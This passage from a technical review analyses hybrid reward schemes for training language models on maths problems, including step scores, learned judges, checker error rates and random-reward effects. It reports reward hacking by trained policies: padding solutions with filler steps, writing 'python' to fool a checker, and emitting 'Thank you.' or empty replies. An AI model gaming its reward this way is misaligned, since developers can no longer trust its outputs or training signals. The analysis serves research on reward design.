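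Each policy was tested on new problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. In greedy decoding, a policy always writes its most likely next token, while in sampling it picks each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Checked result | 30.58 | 27.05 |
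| Checked result and outcome score | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Checked result and step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Checked result and normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| The same, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Checked result and step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Checked result and step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Checked result and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

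Adding the outcome reward model made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that it added no information because training already used the checked result. One would expect this, since the reward model was trained to predict that result.

Training with the process reward model made the policy worse than the starting model after one epoch (one pass through the training problems). The policy had learned to pad its solutions. One solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and continued with a long series of steps that each contained a single word or an emoji. The empty steps scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 each, so the reward model had partly detected the padding, but training added up the scores. The solution's total reward reached 146, while a correct answer earned 5. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse.

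### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r and caps the result at zero:

min(r − η, 0)

Extra steps then cannot raise the total. With a threshold of 0.7, four steps with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0 would earn −0.2, −0.3, 0 and 0.

Delta gives each step a reward equal to its score minus the next step's score. The last step gets 0 because the checked result already rewards it, and the step before it gets its full score. The same four steps get +0.1, −0.5, +0.9 and 0. These add up to 0.5, the first step's score, because the other scores cancel.

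Delta therefore limits the total added reward, but it does not meet the shaping theorem's condition that the policy cannot affect that total. The policy writes the first step, so it can earn more by opening with text that the reward model overrates. In the padded solution, the reward model gave "Understand pattern" a score of 0.98.

The scores of later steps matter too. Training credits each step with the rewards from that step onward, which under Delta come to

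α × (the step's own score) + checked result

where α is the weight on the process reward model. Potential-based shaping would instead credit the step with the checked result minus a number fixed before the policy wrote the step. Under Delta, a solution can no longer collect an unlimited total, but a step that the reward model overrates still gets extra credit, even if it is filler.

With both corrections, greedy accuracy was 0.86 points higher than with the checked result alone. That is weak evidence by itself, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points on 5,000 test problems. But Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other Qwen models. Across all six models, the corrected scores raised greedy accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and sampled accuracy by 1.2, and sampled accuracy rose in every model. The share of problems that a policy solved at least once in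 16 attempts rose by only 0.1 points. The scores seem to have made the policies more reliable on problems they could already solve, but not able to solve many new ones.

### When the checker is wrong

A learned score has more to offer when the program that checks answers is unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors by such programs. When rules that compare mathematical answers make errors, these are mostly false negatives, or rejections of correct answers. In one audit, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and the usual causes were differences in language, formatting or notation. A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it rejects. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference answer.

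Test suites for code more often produce false positives. In one study, an automated attacker tried tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and for 28.5% of them it found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

Let a be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns a on average and a correct answer earns 1 − b. The difference is

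J = 1 − a − b

In a simplified model of training that Gupta and Joshi describe, the speed of learning is proportional to J. The policy learns nothing when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative. J can be calculated for the checkers that Tao and colleagues tried on their 750 responses to hard-to-check problems:

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
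| Strictest rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Middle rule | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Best rule | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Small language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

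The reward model accepts an answer if the answer's score reaches a threshold. At every threshold, the model's J is lower than the best rule's, even on problems that are difficult for rules. Replacing that rule with the model would make the reward less informative.

J also doesn't measure whether the policy can exploit the errors. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to write the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

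A rule that rejects unusual formats discards some good solutions, but it doesn't reward bad ones. Language-model judges more often accept wrong answers. One way to limit this risk is to consult a learned model only after a rule has rejected an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that one such system, TinyV, added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and lengthened each training step by 6%. The learned model can still accept wrong answers, and the TinyV paper does not report how often it does.

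The benefit of a better checker depends on the problems. In the Meta paper *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with three checkers on two sets of problems. Before this training, the model's average accuracy across their tests was 13.3%.

| Training problems | Rule | 1.5B verifier | 120B language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly short numerical answers | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
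| Equations, matrices and similar answers | 16.3% | 9.5% | 31.8% |

On short answers, the choice of checker made little difference. On complex answers, the 120B model worked far better than the rule, while training with the 1.5B verifier left the policy worse than before. Accuracy on a fixed set was again a poor guide to training results, since the 1.5B verifier had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of disputed answers. The rule had agreed on only 6%, but the set was chosen from answers on which the rule disagreed with a strong model.

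### Confining the score to bands

Tao and colleagues call their hybrid method HERO. It takes the rollouts on a problem that received the same verdict, finds their lowest and highest reward-model scores, l and h, and converts each score s into a reward:

Marked wrong: −α + 2α × (s − l)/(h − l)

Marked right: 1 − β + 2β × (s − l)/(h − l)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With α and β both at 0.05, answers marked wrong earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers marked right earn between 0.95 and 1.05, so an answer marked wrong always earns less than one marked right, whatever the reward model's score.

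The learned score's effect on training depends on how many rollouts in the group are right. Suppose one of eight is right and the scores of the other seven are evenly spaced. Using the check alone, GRPO would give each of the seven an advantage of −0.38. HERO spreads their advantages between −0.53 and −0.22, so training still discourages all of them. If all eight are wrong and their scores are evenly spaced, HERO's advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53. Training then reinforces the highest-scoring wrong answer more strongly than it would a right answer in a half-solved group, where right answers have an advantage of +1. Narrowing HERO's score band would not change the advantages in the all-wrong group.

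HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely. The weight is an S-shaped function of the scores' standard deviation and ranges from 0.4 to 3.0 in the experiments.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, after a short round of fine-tuning that brought it to 48.2% on four checkable tests and 47.1% on two hard-to-check tests. A rule marked the checkable tests and GPT-4o marked the others. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on the checkable tests, then on the hard-to-check ones:

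| Reward | Trained on checkable problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 56.4% / 54.6% | 55.1% / 53.7% |
| Rule | 58.3% / 57.1% | 47.4% / 54.2% |
| 1.5B verifier | 58.6% / 58.4% | 53.8% / 54.0% |
| 7B language model as verifier | 58.1% / 62.5% | 55.6% / 54.5% |
| HERO | 62.0% / 66.3% | 56.8% / 56.5% |

HERO had the highest averages in both settings. It also did best when half of the training problems came from each set, with 58.8% and 64.1%.

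The reward model's results on hard-to-check problems probably come from an early stage of training. In a separate plot of training on these problems, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero at step 150, while the average score kept rising. On checkable problems, training with the reward model alone was stable.

### Where HERO's gain comes from

HERO could help by recovering correct answers that the rule rejects, by ranking the rollouts in groups with identical verdicts, or by concentrating on certain problems.

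The two verifiers help test the first explanation because they accept some correct answers that a rule rejects, but don't rank answers that receive the same verdict. For policies trained on checkable problems, replacing the rule with either verifier changed accuracy on the checkable tests by at most 0.3 points, while HERO added 3.7. Recovering rejected answers therefore probably explains little of that gain. On the hard-to-check tests, however, the 7B verifier added 5.4 points, compared with HERO's 9.2.

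For policies trained on hard-to-check problems, the 7B verifier gained 8.2 points on the checkable tests and HERO gained 9.4, so a better check could provide most of HERO's gain there. However, the "hard-to-check" label is imprecise. The researchers built this training set by generating an answer to each problem and keeping the problems whose answers failed the rule. Some of those answers must have been wrong, so the set probably contains many problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

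Some evidence supports the explanation based on ranking. Grading the answers marked wrong, while giving a flat reward to those marked right, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the checkable tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check problems. But the graded answers came both from groups where every answer was marked wrong and from groups with some right answers. An experiment could separate the effects of the two by turning off the score in one kind of group at a time.

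Tao and colleagues also measured how well the reward model ranks answers within a group. In a batch of training rollouts, its average AUC against the rule's verdicts was 0.79 and the median was 0.92. Computing AUC requires both right and wrong answers, so these figures exclude groups in which every answer failed, where the score has the most influence.

The rule's errors make those groups harder to interpret. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule's errors on eight rollouts of the same problem. A rule that fails to parse one correct answer will often reject the others too. If it rejects eight correct answers, training on their ranking by score makes the model less likely to produce about half of them, whereas training on the check alone would have left their probabilities unchanged.

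Reweighting explains at most part of the result. Without it, HERO still reached 60.8% on the checkable tests and kept about two thirds of its gain over the rule. As written, the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by the standard deviation. The researchers call the technique "advantage reweighting", so perhaps they applied the weight after that division. If they did not, the difference between the runs with and without reweighting was mostly chance.

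Two other experiments show that the bands mattered more than the quality of the score. Weighted sums of the rule's verdict and the reward model's score, without bands, gave between 55.9% and 58.7% on the checkable tests, about the same as the rule alone or worse. Replacing HERO's 7B reward model with a 72B version changed the result from 62.0% to 62.8% on the checkable tests and from 73.2% to 71.4% on one hard-to-check test. The hard-to-check test has only 250 problems, so each result on it has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

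If much of the gain comes from failed groups, He and colleagues' invented rewards might produce some of it without a learned score. Their experiments and HERO's used different models and tests, so only a direct comparison could show whether HERO's ranking adds anything. *VeriGate* uses a learned score from a process reward model, and only when every rollout fails. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward.

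### Rewarding a different quality

A score can also measure something that the checker ignores. Policies trained on checked answers often write long solutions with repeated or irrelevant steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained a 3B model to rate how concise a solution is, using about 66,000 examples labelled by a larger model. They then used the reward

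R × [1 + α × c × (s + d)]

Here R is the checked result, c is the conciseness score and α sets the size of the bonus. The term s shrinks during training. The term d grows with the share of correct rollouts, so the bonus is larger on easier problems.

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever its learned score, so a group of eight failures still provides no gradient. Any benefit must come from groups with at least one correct answer. When every rollout in a group is correct, training now favours the more concise solutions.

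Compared with GRPO on the checked result alone, this reward shortened Qwen2.5-7B's solutions by 19.9% and raised its average accuracy on five tests from 39.3% to about 42.5%, a relative gain of 8.1%. The accuracy gain is weak evidence because some of the tests are very small. One extra correct answer on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, adds 0.7 points to the average.

A bonus calculated from length alone worked much worse. It cut the average solution to MATH-500 problems from 536 tokens to 291, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 63.4% because the policy had begun to skip the reasoning and output memorised answers. Unlike the length bonus, the learned score could distinguish a solution that left out repetition from one that left out reasoning.

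### Rewards that separate outputs more widely

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another way a learned score could help, even if it is less accurate than the true reward. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward across a policy's outputs for a problem. If all likely outputs earn nearly the same reward, shifting probability between them hardly changes the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero.

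Let V be the average reward variance under the starting policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

Cutting V to an eighth of its value therefore doubles the minimum time. The same bound applies to the true reward when training uses a substitute reward. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, which keeps an initially small gradient from growing quickly.

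A reward model that ranks pairs of outputs accurately can still make training slow. It could put every output in the right order but give the likely ones nearly equal scores, such as 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Razin and colleagues construct a case in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong is fast because it scores one good output much higher than the rest.

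They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that they trained to answer general requests. Their "ground truth" was ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They used its judgements to train other reward models, then adjusted all the rewards to the same scale:

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
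| Ground truth with its differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| Reward model trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Reward model trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |

Training on the compressed ground truth raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised it faster than training on the ground truth. This advantage disappeared with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors.

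The best reward model also depends on the policy. In experiments that trained several language models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for every language model. The reward model with the highest reward variance produced the largest increases in its own score but was too inaccurate to produce the largest increases in the true reward.

These results may not apply to checked answers. ArmoRM gives graded scores to answers that no program can mark, and its reward variance was fairly low. A verdict of 0 or 1 separates right from wrong as widely as the scale allows, and a calibrated prediction of that verdict cannot have a higher variance. In the control arm of the surrogate paradox example, correct predictions had a sixth of the outcomes' variance. Training on such predictions would raise the theorem's minimum time by a factor of about 1.8.

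A calibrated score also wouldn't help on problems that the policy almost never solves, because its average on them must be close to 0, so the scores can't vary much. A score can separate failed attempts widely only if it is miscalibrated or measures something other than the chance of passing. HERO separates them by stretching the scores within each group.

### Gains from random rewards

An experiment on hybrid rewards also needs a control in which the added score contains no information, because even random rewards can raise accuracy. Gupta and Joshi recount that in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

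A reward that is independent of the output has an expected gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline does, so the improvement must come from some other part of training or testing. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how much one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping under random rewards amplifies behaviors the model already has, and that Qwen2.5-Math already had a useful tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

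*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. It finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, or how evenly the policy spreads probability over its options. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also finds that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the policy anything and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers therefore generated new arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect inside the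 network and also attributes it to shortcuts based on memorised answers.

Memorised tests may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "problems" made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers conclude that a prompt can bring out abilities the starting model already has, and that some random updates then reinforce those abilities.

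Gao and colleagues used only Qwen models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used at least one Qwen model. If almost any training improves a Qwen model, the run with the check alone benefits too, so the difference between it and the hybrid run can still be informative. HERO also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on the Llama-based OctoThinker-8B, where it scored 40.1% on the checkable tests, compared with 37.6% for the rule alone and 38.1% for the reward model alone.

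The added score might still help for reasons unrelated to what the reward model has learned. HERO, for instance, makes updates on groups that training with the check alone would skip, and those extra updates might act like random rewards. A suitable control would shuffle the reward model's scores among rollouts with the same verdict on the same problem. The bands and the number of updates would stay the same, but within a band, a rollout's score would no longer depend on its content. If the gain survived, it could not be due to what the reward model has learned. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues report such a run.

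### Judges trained on the policy's own solutions

In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as a judge that reasons in writing before it scores a solution. They trained versions of the judge on solutions from different models, with a 120B model labelling each solution right or wrong. Without seeing the reference answers, the judge then supplied the whole reward for training a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B. Before this training, the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions was 35.2%.

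| Solutions used to train the judge | Policy's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (the policy itself) | 43.4% |

All three trained judges had become more accurate on new solutions from the model whose solutions they were trained on. But the policy benefited only when the judge had been trained on the policy's own solutions. The differences are small for five competitions of about 30 problems each, but they agree with the results of Razin and colleagues, whose reward models also improved the policy more when trained on its own outputs.

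These policies learned from problems that are hard to check with rules. On problems that a rule could check, the policy reached 41.2% when the judge trained on its solutions replaced the rule entirely, compared with 39.6% when trained with the rule. A version of the judge that could see the reference answers did no better, at 40.9%, so the judge's advantage probably did not come from more accurate verdicts. The judge scores the whole solution and can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

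The judge was also about 19 times the size of the policy, and an even larger model had supplied its labels. Some of its advantage may therefore come from knowledge outside the policy's checked results. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own solutions, the policy reached 37.8%, compared with 38.8% when the same judge was left untrained.

They trained each judge once, before the policy began to change. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as training proceeds. Developers who check every rollout can prevent some of this by retraining the reward model on the new results. Moonshot did something similar for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. It used a critic, a language model that compares answers to open-ended requests, and kept updating it on the current policy's checked results from other tasks. The critic judges answers to tasks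 that no program can check, so Kimi K2's training doesn't show whether an updated score adds anything to a checked result.

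## Training experiments with step scores and value models

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) judged positions in two ways. A value network predicted the winner, and a fast, simple policy played the game to the end, where the rules decide the winner. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues tested the prediction alone, the played-out games alone and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture won at least 95% of its games against the other versions. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), dropped the played-out games and relied on its network, so the benefit of mixing probably depended on how good the network was.

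AlphaGo used these estimates to choose moves. In training a language model, developers use similar estimates to decide which steps to reinforce, and can again get them from a network or by finishing a partial attempt several times. If training with these estimates works better than training on the checked result alone, the reason may be less noisy updates, more accurate credit for each step, or more computation per problem.

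If the estimates for each step are accurate for the current policy, crediting steps separately reduces noise in the update without changing its average. The average changes only if the estimates are wrong or are based on something else, such as another policy or people's judgements.

### Value models and fresh rollouts

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's value model with fresh rollouts. At the end of each step, the current policy finishes the solution nine more times, and the estimated value is the share of these continuations that pass. The step's advantage is the change in that share over the step. A program checks every continuation, so the method needs no learned score.

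They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition problems, using settings they had tuned for PPO. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO for both models on both sets of problems, and its lead over PPO was larger on the competition problems. Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy there:

| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
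|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step with PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step with VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in training steps | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

(The figures for the smaller model don't quite fit together. Nine times fewer steps, each 4.75 times as long, would cut the time by a factor of about 1.9.)

To test the value model, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of many partial solutions from 256 continuations each. The value model explained 70–90% of the variance, so it was well trained by the usual measure. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same text, the value model identified the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Both results can be true because a model can explain most of the variance just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones.

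However, the poor value model did not necessarily bias PPO's advantage estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best, and at that setting the value model is only a baseline, so its errors only add noise. VinePPO's estimates are also unbiased, so it should outperform PPO mainly because its estimates are less noisy. For a step that lowers the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.4, PPO's advantage estimate has a standard deviation of 0.49 with an accurate baseline. VinePPO's has a standard deviation of 0.23 with nine continuations sampled from before the step and nine from after it. Accuracy also rose when Kazemnejad and colleagues increased the number of continuations from one to three to nine, which affects only the noise.

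VinePPO is therefore evidence that step estimates can help when the final result is already checked, but those estimates came from more checking.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, argues that value models work well if developers train them properly. Ordinary PPO failed on long solutions. The policy stopped reasoning and scored only 5% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. Yue and colleagues blame two common practices. Developers often start the value model from a reward model, which gives low scores to unfinished text, so continuing almost any solution looks like progress. They also often set λ to 0.95, so the checked result barely affects the credit given to early tokens.

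VAPO first trains the value model on the final results of a fixed policy. During the main training, the value model continues to learn from final results, while the policy uses a λ that depends on the solution's length l in tokens:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

VAPO sets the policy's λ to 0.8 for a solution of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The policy still relies heavily on the value model, which is much more than a baseline. In a long solution, the checked result has a weight of about 37% in the credit for a token 5% of the way back from the end, and less than 0.01% for a token at the midpoint.

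Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and removed each of their seven changes to PPO in turn. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, has no value model.

| Method | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the value model first | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for value model and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without a length-dependent λ | 45 |
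| VAPO without a wider clipping range | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct solutions | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated attempts at each problem | 55 |

The three changes to the value model and λ matter a great deal, but removing them shows only that a badly trained value model does harm. The comparison with DAPO is more relevant. VAPO leads by 10 points, but part of that lead comes from directly imitating correct solutions, which DAPO does not do. Without that imitation, the lead is 4 points, or about one problem in 30. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60–61, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the lead, although success on so few problems may not carry over to others.

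VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% of its update steps, not counting the compute needed to run and train the value model. Yue and colleagues also mention Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project whose value model used final results instead of bootstrapped estimates. That project only matched methods without a value model. This fits the idea that a learned baseline adds little to a group average and that VAPO benefits from crediting individual steps, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the value model's accuracy and the interaction of VAPO's parts among the open questions.

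### Progress under a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, designed a step reward that does change the average update. Their process advantage verifier (PAV) predicts how much a step changes the chance that a second policy, called the prover, would reach the right answer. Training then credits each step with

Q + α × A_prover

where Q is the current policy's chance of passing after the step, A_prover is the prover's change in chance, and α is a weight.

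The prover has to differ from the current policy. If they were the same, A_prover would equal Q − V, where V is the policy's chance of passing before the step, and the credit would be

(1 + α)Q − αV

V does not depend on which step the policy writes, so it is only a baseline. The average update would be the update from checked results multiplied by 1 + α.

The prover also has to be moderately strong. A prover that succeeds from almost anywhere sees no progress in any step, and neither does one that always fails. Setlur and colleagues build some provers by giving a policy K attempts and counting a success if any attempt passes. Suppose a good step raises the policy's chance in one attempt from 5% to 15%:

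| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 |
| 32 | 81% | 99% | 19 |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |

Giving the prover four attempts nearly triples the measured progress but never changes which of two steps from the same text looks better, because the step more likely to succeed in one attempt is also more likely to succeed in four. It widens differences that the verdicts already contain, much as high reward variance does in Razin and colleagues' theory. When Setlur and colleagues used PAVs to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

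Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update, assuming exact values. The bound rises when the prover's values differ more across the steps the policy generates, and falls when they conflict with the policy's own values.

They then trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on competition problems. PAVs improved the starting models by 11% and 15%, over 7% more than an outcome reward alone in each case. Training with PAVs also reached the same accuracy about six times faster. That figure counts training iterations, so it leaves out the many continuations that the researchers had to sample beforehand to label the PAVs' training data. (Their formula defines the outcome reward as a match with the known answer, although they name those runs after outcome reward models.)

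The best prover for both models was an early version of the 2B model. It was weaker than the 9B policy it helped to train, so the 9B policy did not simply copy a stronger teacher. A small artificial task also supports the explanation based on credit. The policy had to write a hidden sequence of tokens, and the researchers calculated the step rewards exactly instead of learning them. Training with these rewards was about ten times as sample-efficient as training on the outcome alone, but only with provers of intermediate strength.

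Among problems that the original fine-tuned model had not solved in 256 attempts, the policy trained with PAVs solved substantially more than the policy trained on outcomes alone. This may be because PAVs can reinforce a useful step in a failed rollout, even if every other rollout on the problem fails too.

But the shaping theorem's guarantee does not apply to PAVs, because they credit each step only with its own progress and not with the later changes that would cancel it. The policy can therefore earn credit for reaching a state from which the prover does well but the policy does not. Rewarding steps with the prover's chance of success instead of its progress is worse. When Setlur and colleagues tried this with a strong prover, the policy learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

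### Step rewards from verdicts and human labels

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps retraining its reward model on the current policy's checked results. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) provides the method for obtaining step rewards from such a model. The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, and its score for a solution y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

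Here π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a scale. Training makes the score high for solutions that pass and low for those that fail. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score splits into one term for each token:

r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text)]

These terms are the step rewards, and they require no step labels. Training the model on additional step labels brought no further improvement, which agrees with Jia and colleagues' argument that outcomes contain nearly as much information as step labels.

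According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the reward model on each batch of rollouts and combines the model's step rewards with the checked results. PRIME uses the other rollouts on the same problem as a baseline.

If training credits each token with the sum of the step rewards from that token onward, without discounting, the average update is the same as if PRIME's reward model had scored only the finished solution. By the formula, that sum equals the score of the whole solution minus the score of the text before the token. The earlier text is already fixed when the policy chooses the token, so its score acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. The step rewards may reduce noise, but otherwise they add only an outcome reward model's prediction of verdicts already available in training. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding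 such a prediction made almost no difference, though they did not keep updating the reward model.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared a PRIME-trained model with two others trained from the same base model on checked answers alone. The PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests, and the others averaged 48.0% and 48.3%. The three projects used different training recipes, so these small differences are weak evidence about the effect of the step rewards.

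*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of reward may generalise worse than an ordinary reward model's score when the solutions change, perhaps because it relies more on superficial features of individual tokens. Continual retraining reduces this risk because the reward model always learns from recent solutions.

Cheng and colleagues' own method, PURE, uses different information. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had judged the individual steps of solutions. They also replaced the sum of later step scores with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and every step after it gets 0. With scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, the first two steps each get 0.4 and the last two get nothing. Ten more steps with scores of 0.9 would not change this. (In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by giving low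 scores much more weight.)

They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy on five tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Checked results for all problems | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores alone | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, with checked results for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

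With summed step scores, training collapsed after 25 training steps. With the minimum score instead of the sum, step scores alone did about as well as checked results. Runs with step scores also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. Combining step scores with checked results worked best for all three models, even though it used the correct answers to only 800 problems. The human labels probably supplied information that the checked results did not.

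The combination's largest gain over checked results alone was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 5 points averaged over five tests. However, 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, and the average gain on the other four tests was only 0.6 points. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing because they appear on four of the five tests. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favours methods that peak early and then decline.

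In every experiment that trained on step scores alone, the policy eventually learned to exploit the reward model, and performance declined. In one run, the pass rate fell sharply after 270 training steps while the scores rose. The policy had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when no solution followed. Adding checked results for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. Using the minimum step score as the reward stops the policy from gaining reward by adding steps, but it cannot correct a reward model that gives a high score to a solution with no steps.

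### Separating noise, credit and computation

A further run would help explain gains like these by replacing the learned step scores with the current policy's own values, estimated from many continuations. If those values worked equally well, the learned scores probably helped by reducing noise. If the learned scores worked better, they probably contributed knowledge or credit that the current policy's results lacked.

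The other run would use only checked results but the same total computation, including the computation needed to label data and train the reward model. It could use the extra computation for larger groups of rollouts. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 96% chance. More computation therefore solves part of the problem that step scores are meant to solve.

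Kazemnejad and colleagues' timings are a partial test of this kind, but they compare VinePPO only with PPO. A stronger test would compare VinePPO with a GRPO run that used VinePPO's extra time for larger groups.

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence about noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on both step scores and verifiable outcomes, and compared two baselines: a value model and the average of the other rollouts. The value model made learning slightly slower at first and slightly more stable near the end. It also added about 30% to the time needed to compute and apply updates, so they chose the average.

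### DeepSeek's case for rules alone

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a second reason, besides reward hacking, for avoiding learned rewards on reasoning tasks. Reward models need retraining as the policy changes, which takes a lot of computation and complicates training. This objection applies to PRIME, which retrains its reward model on every batch.

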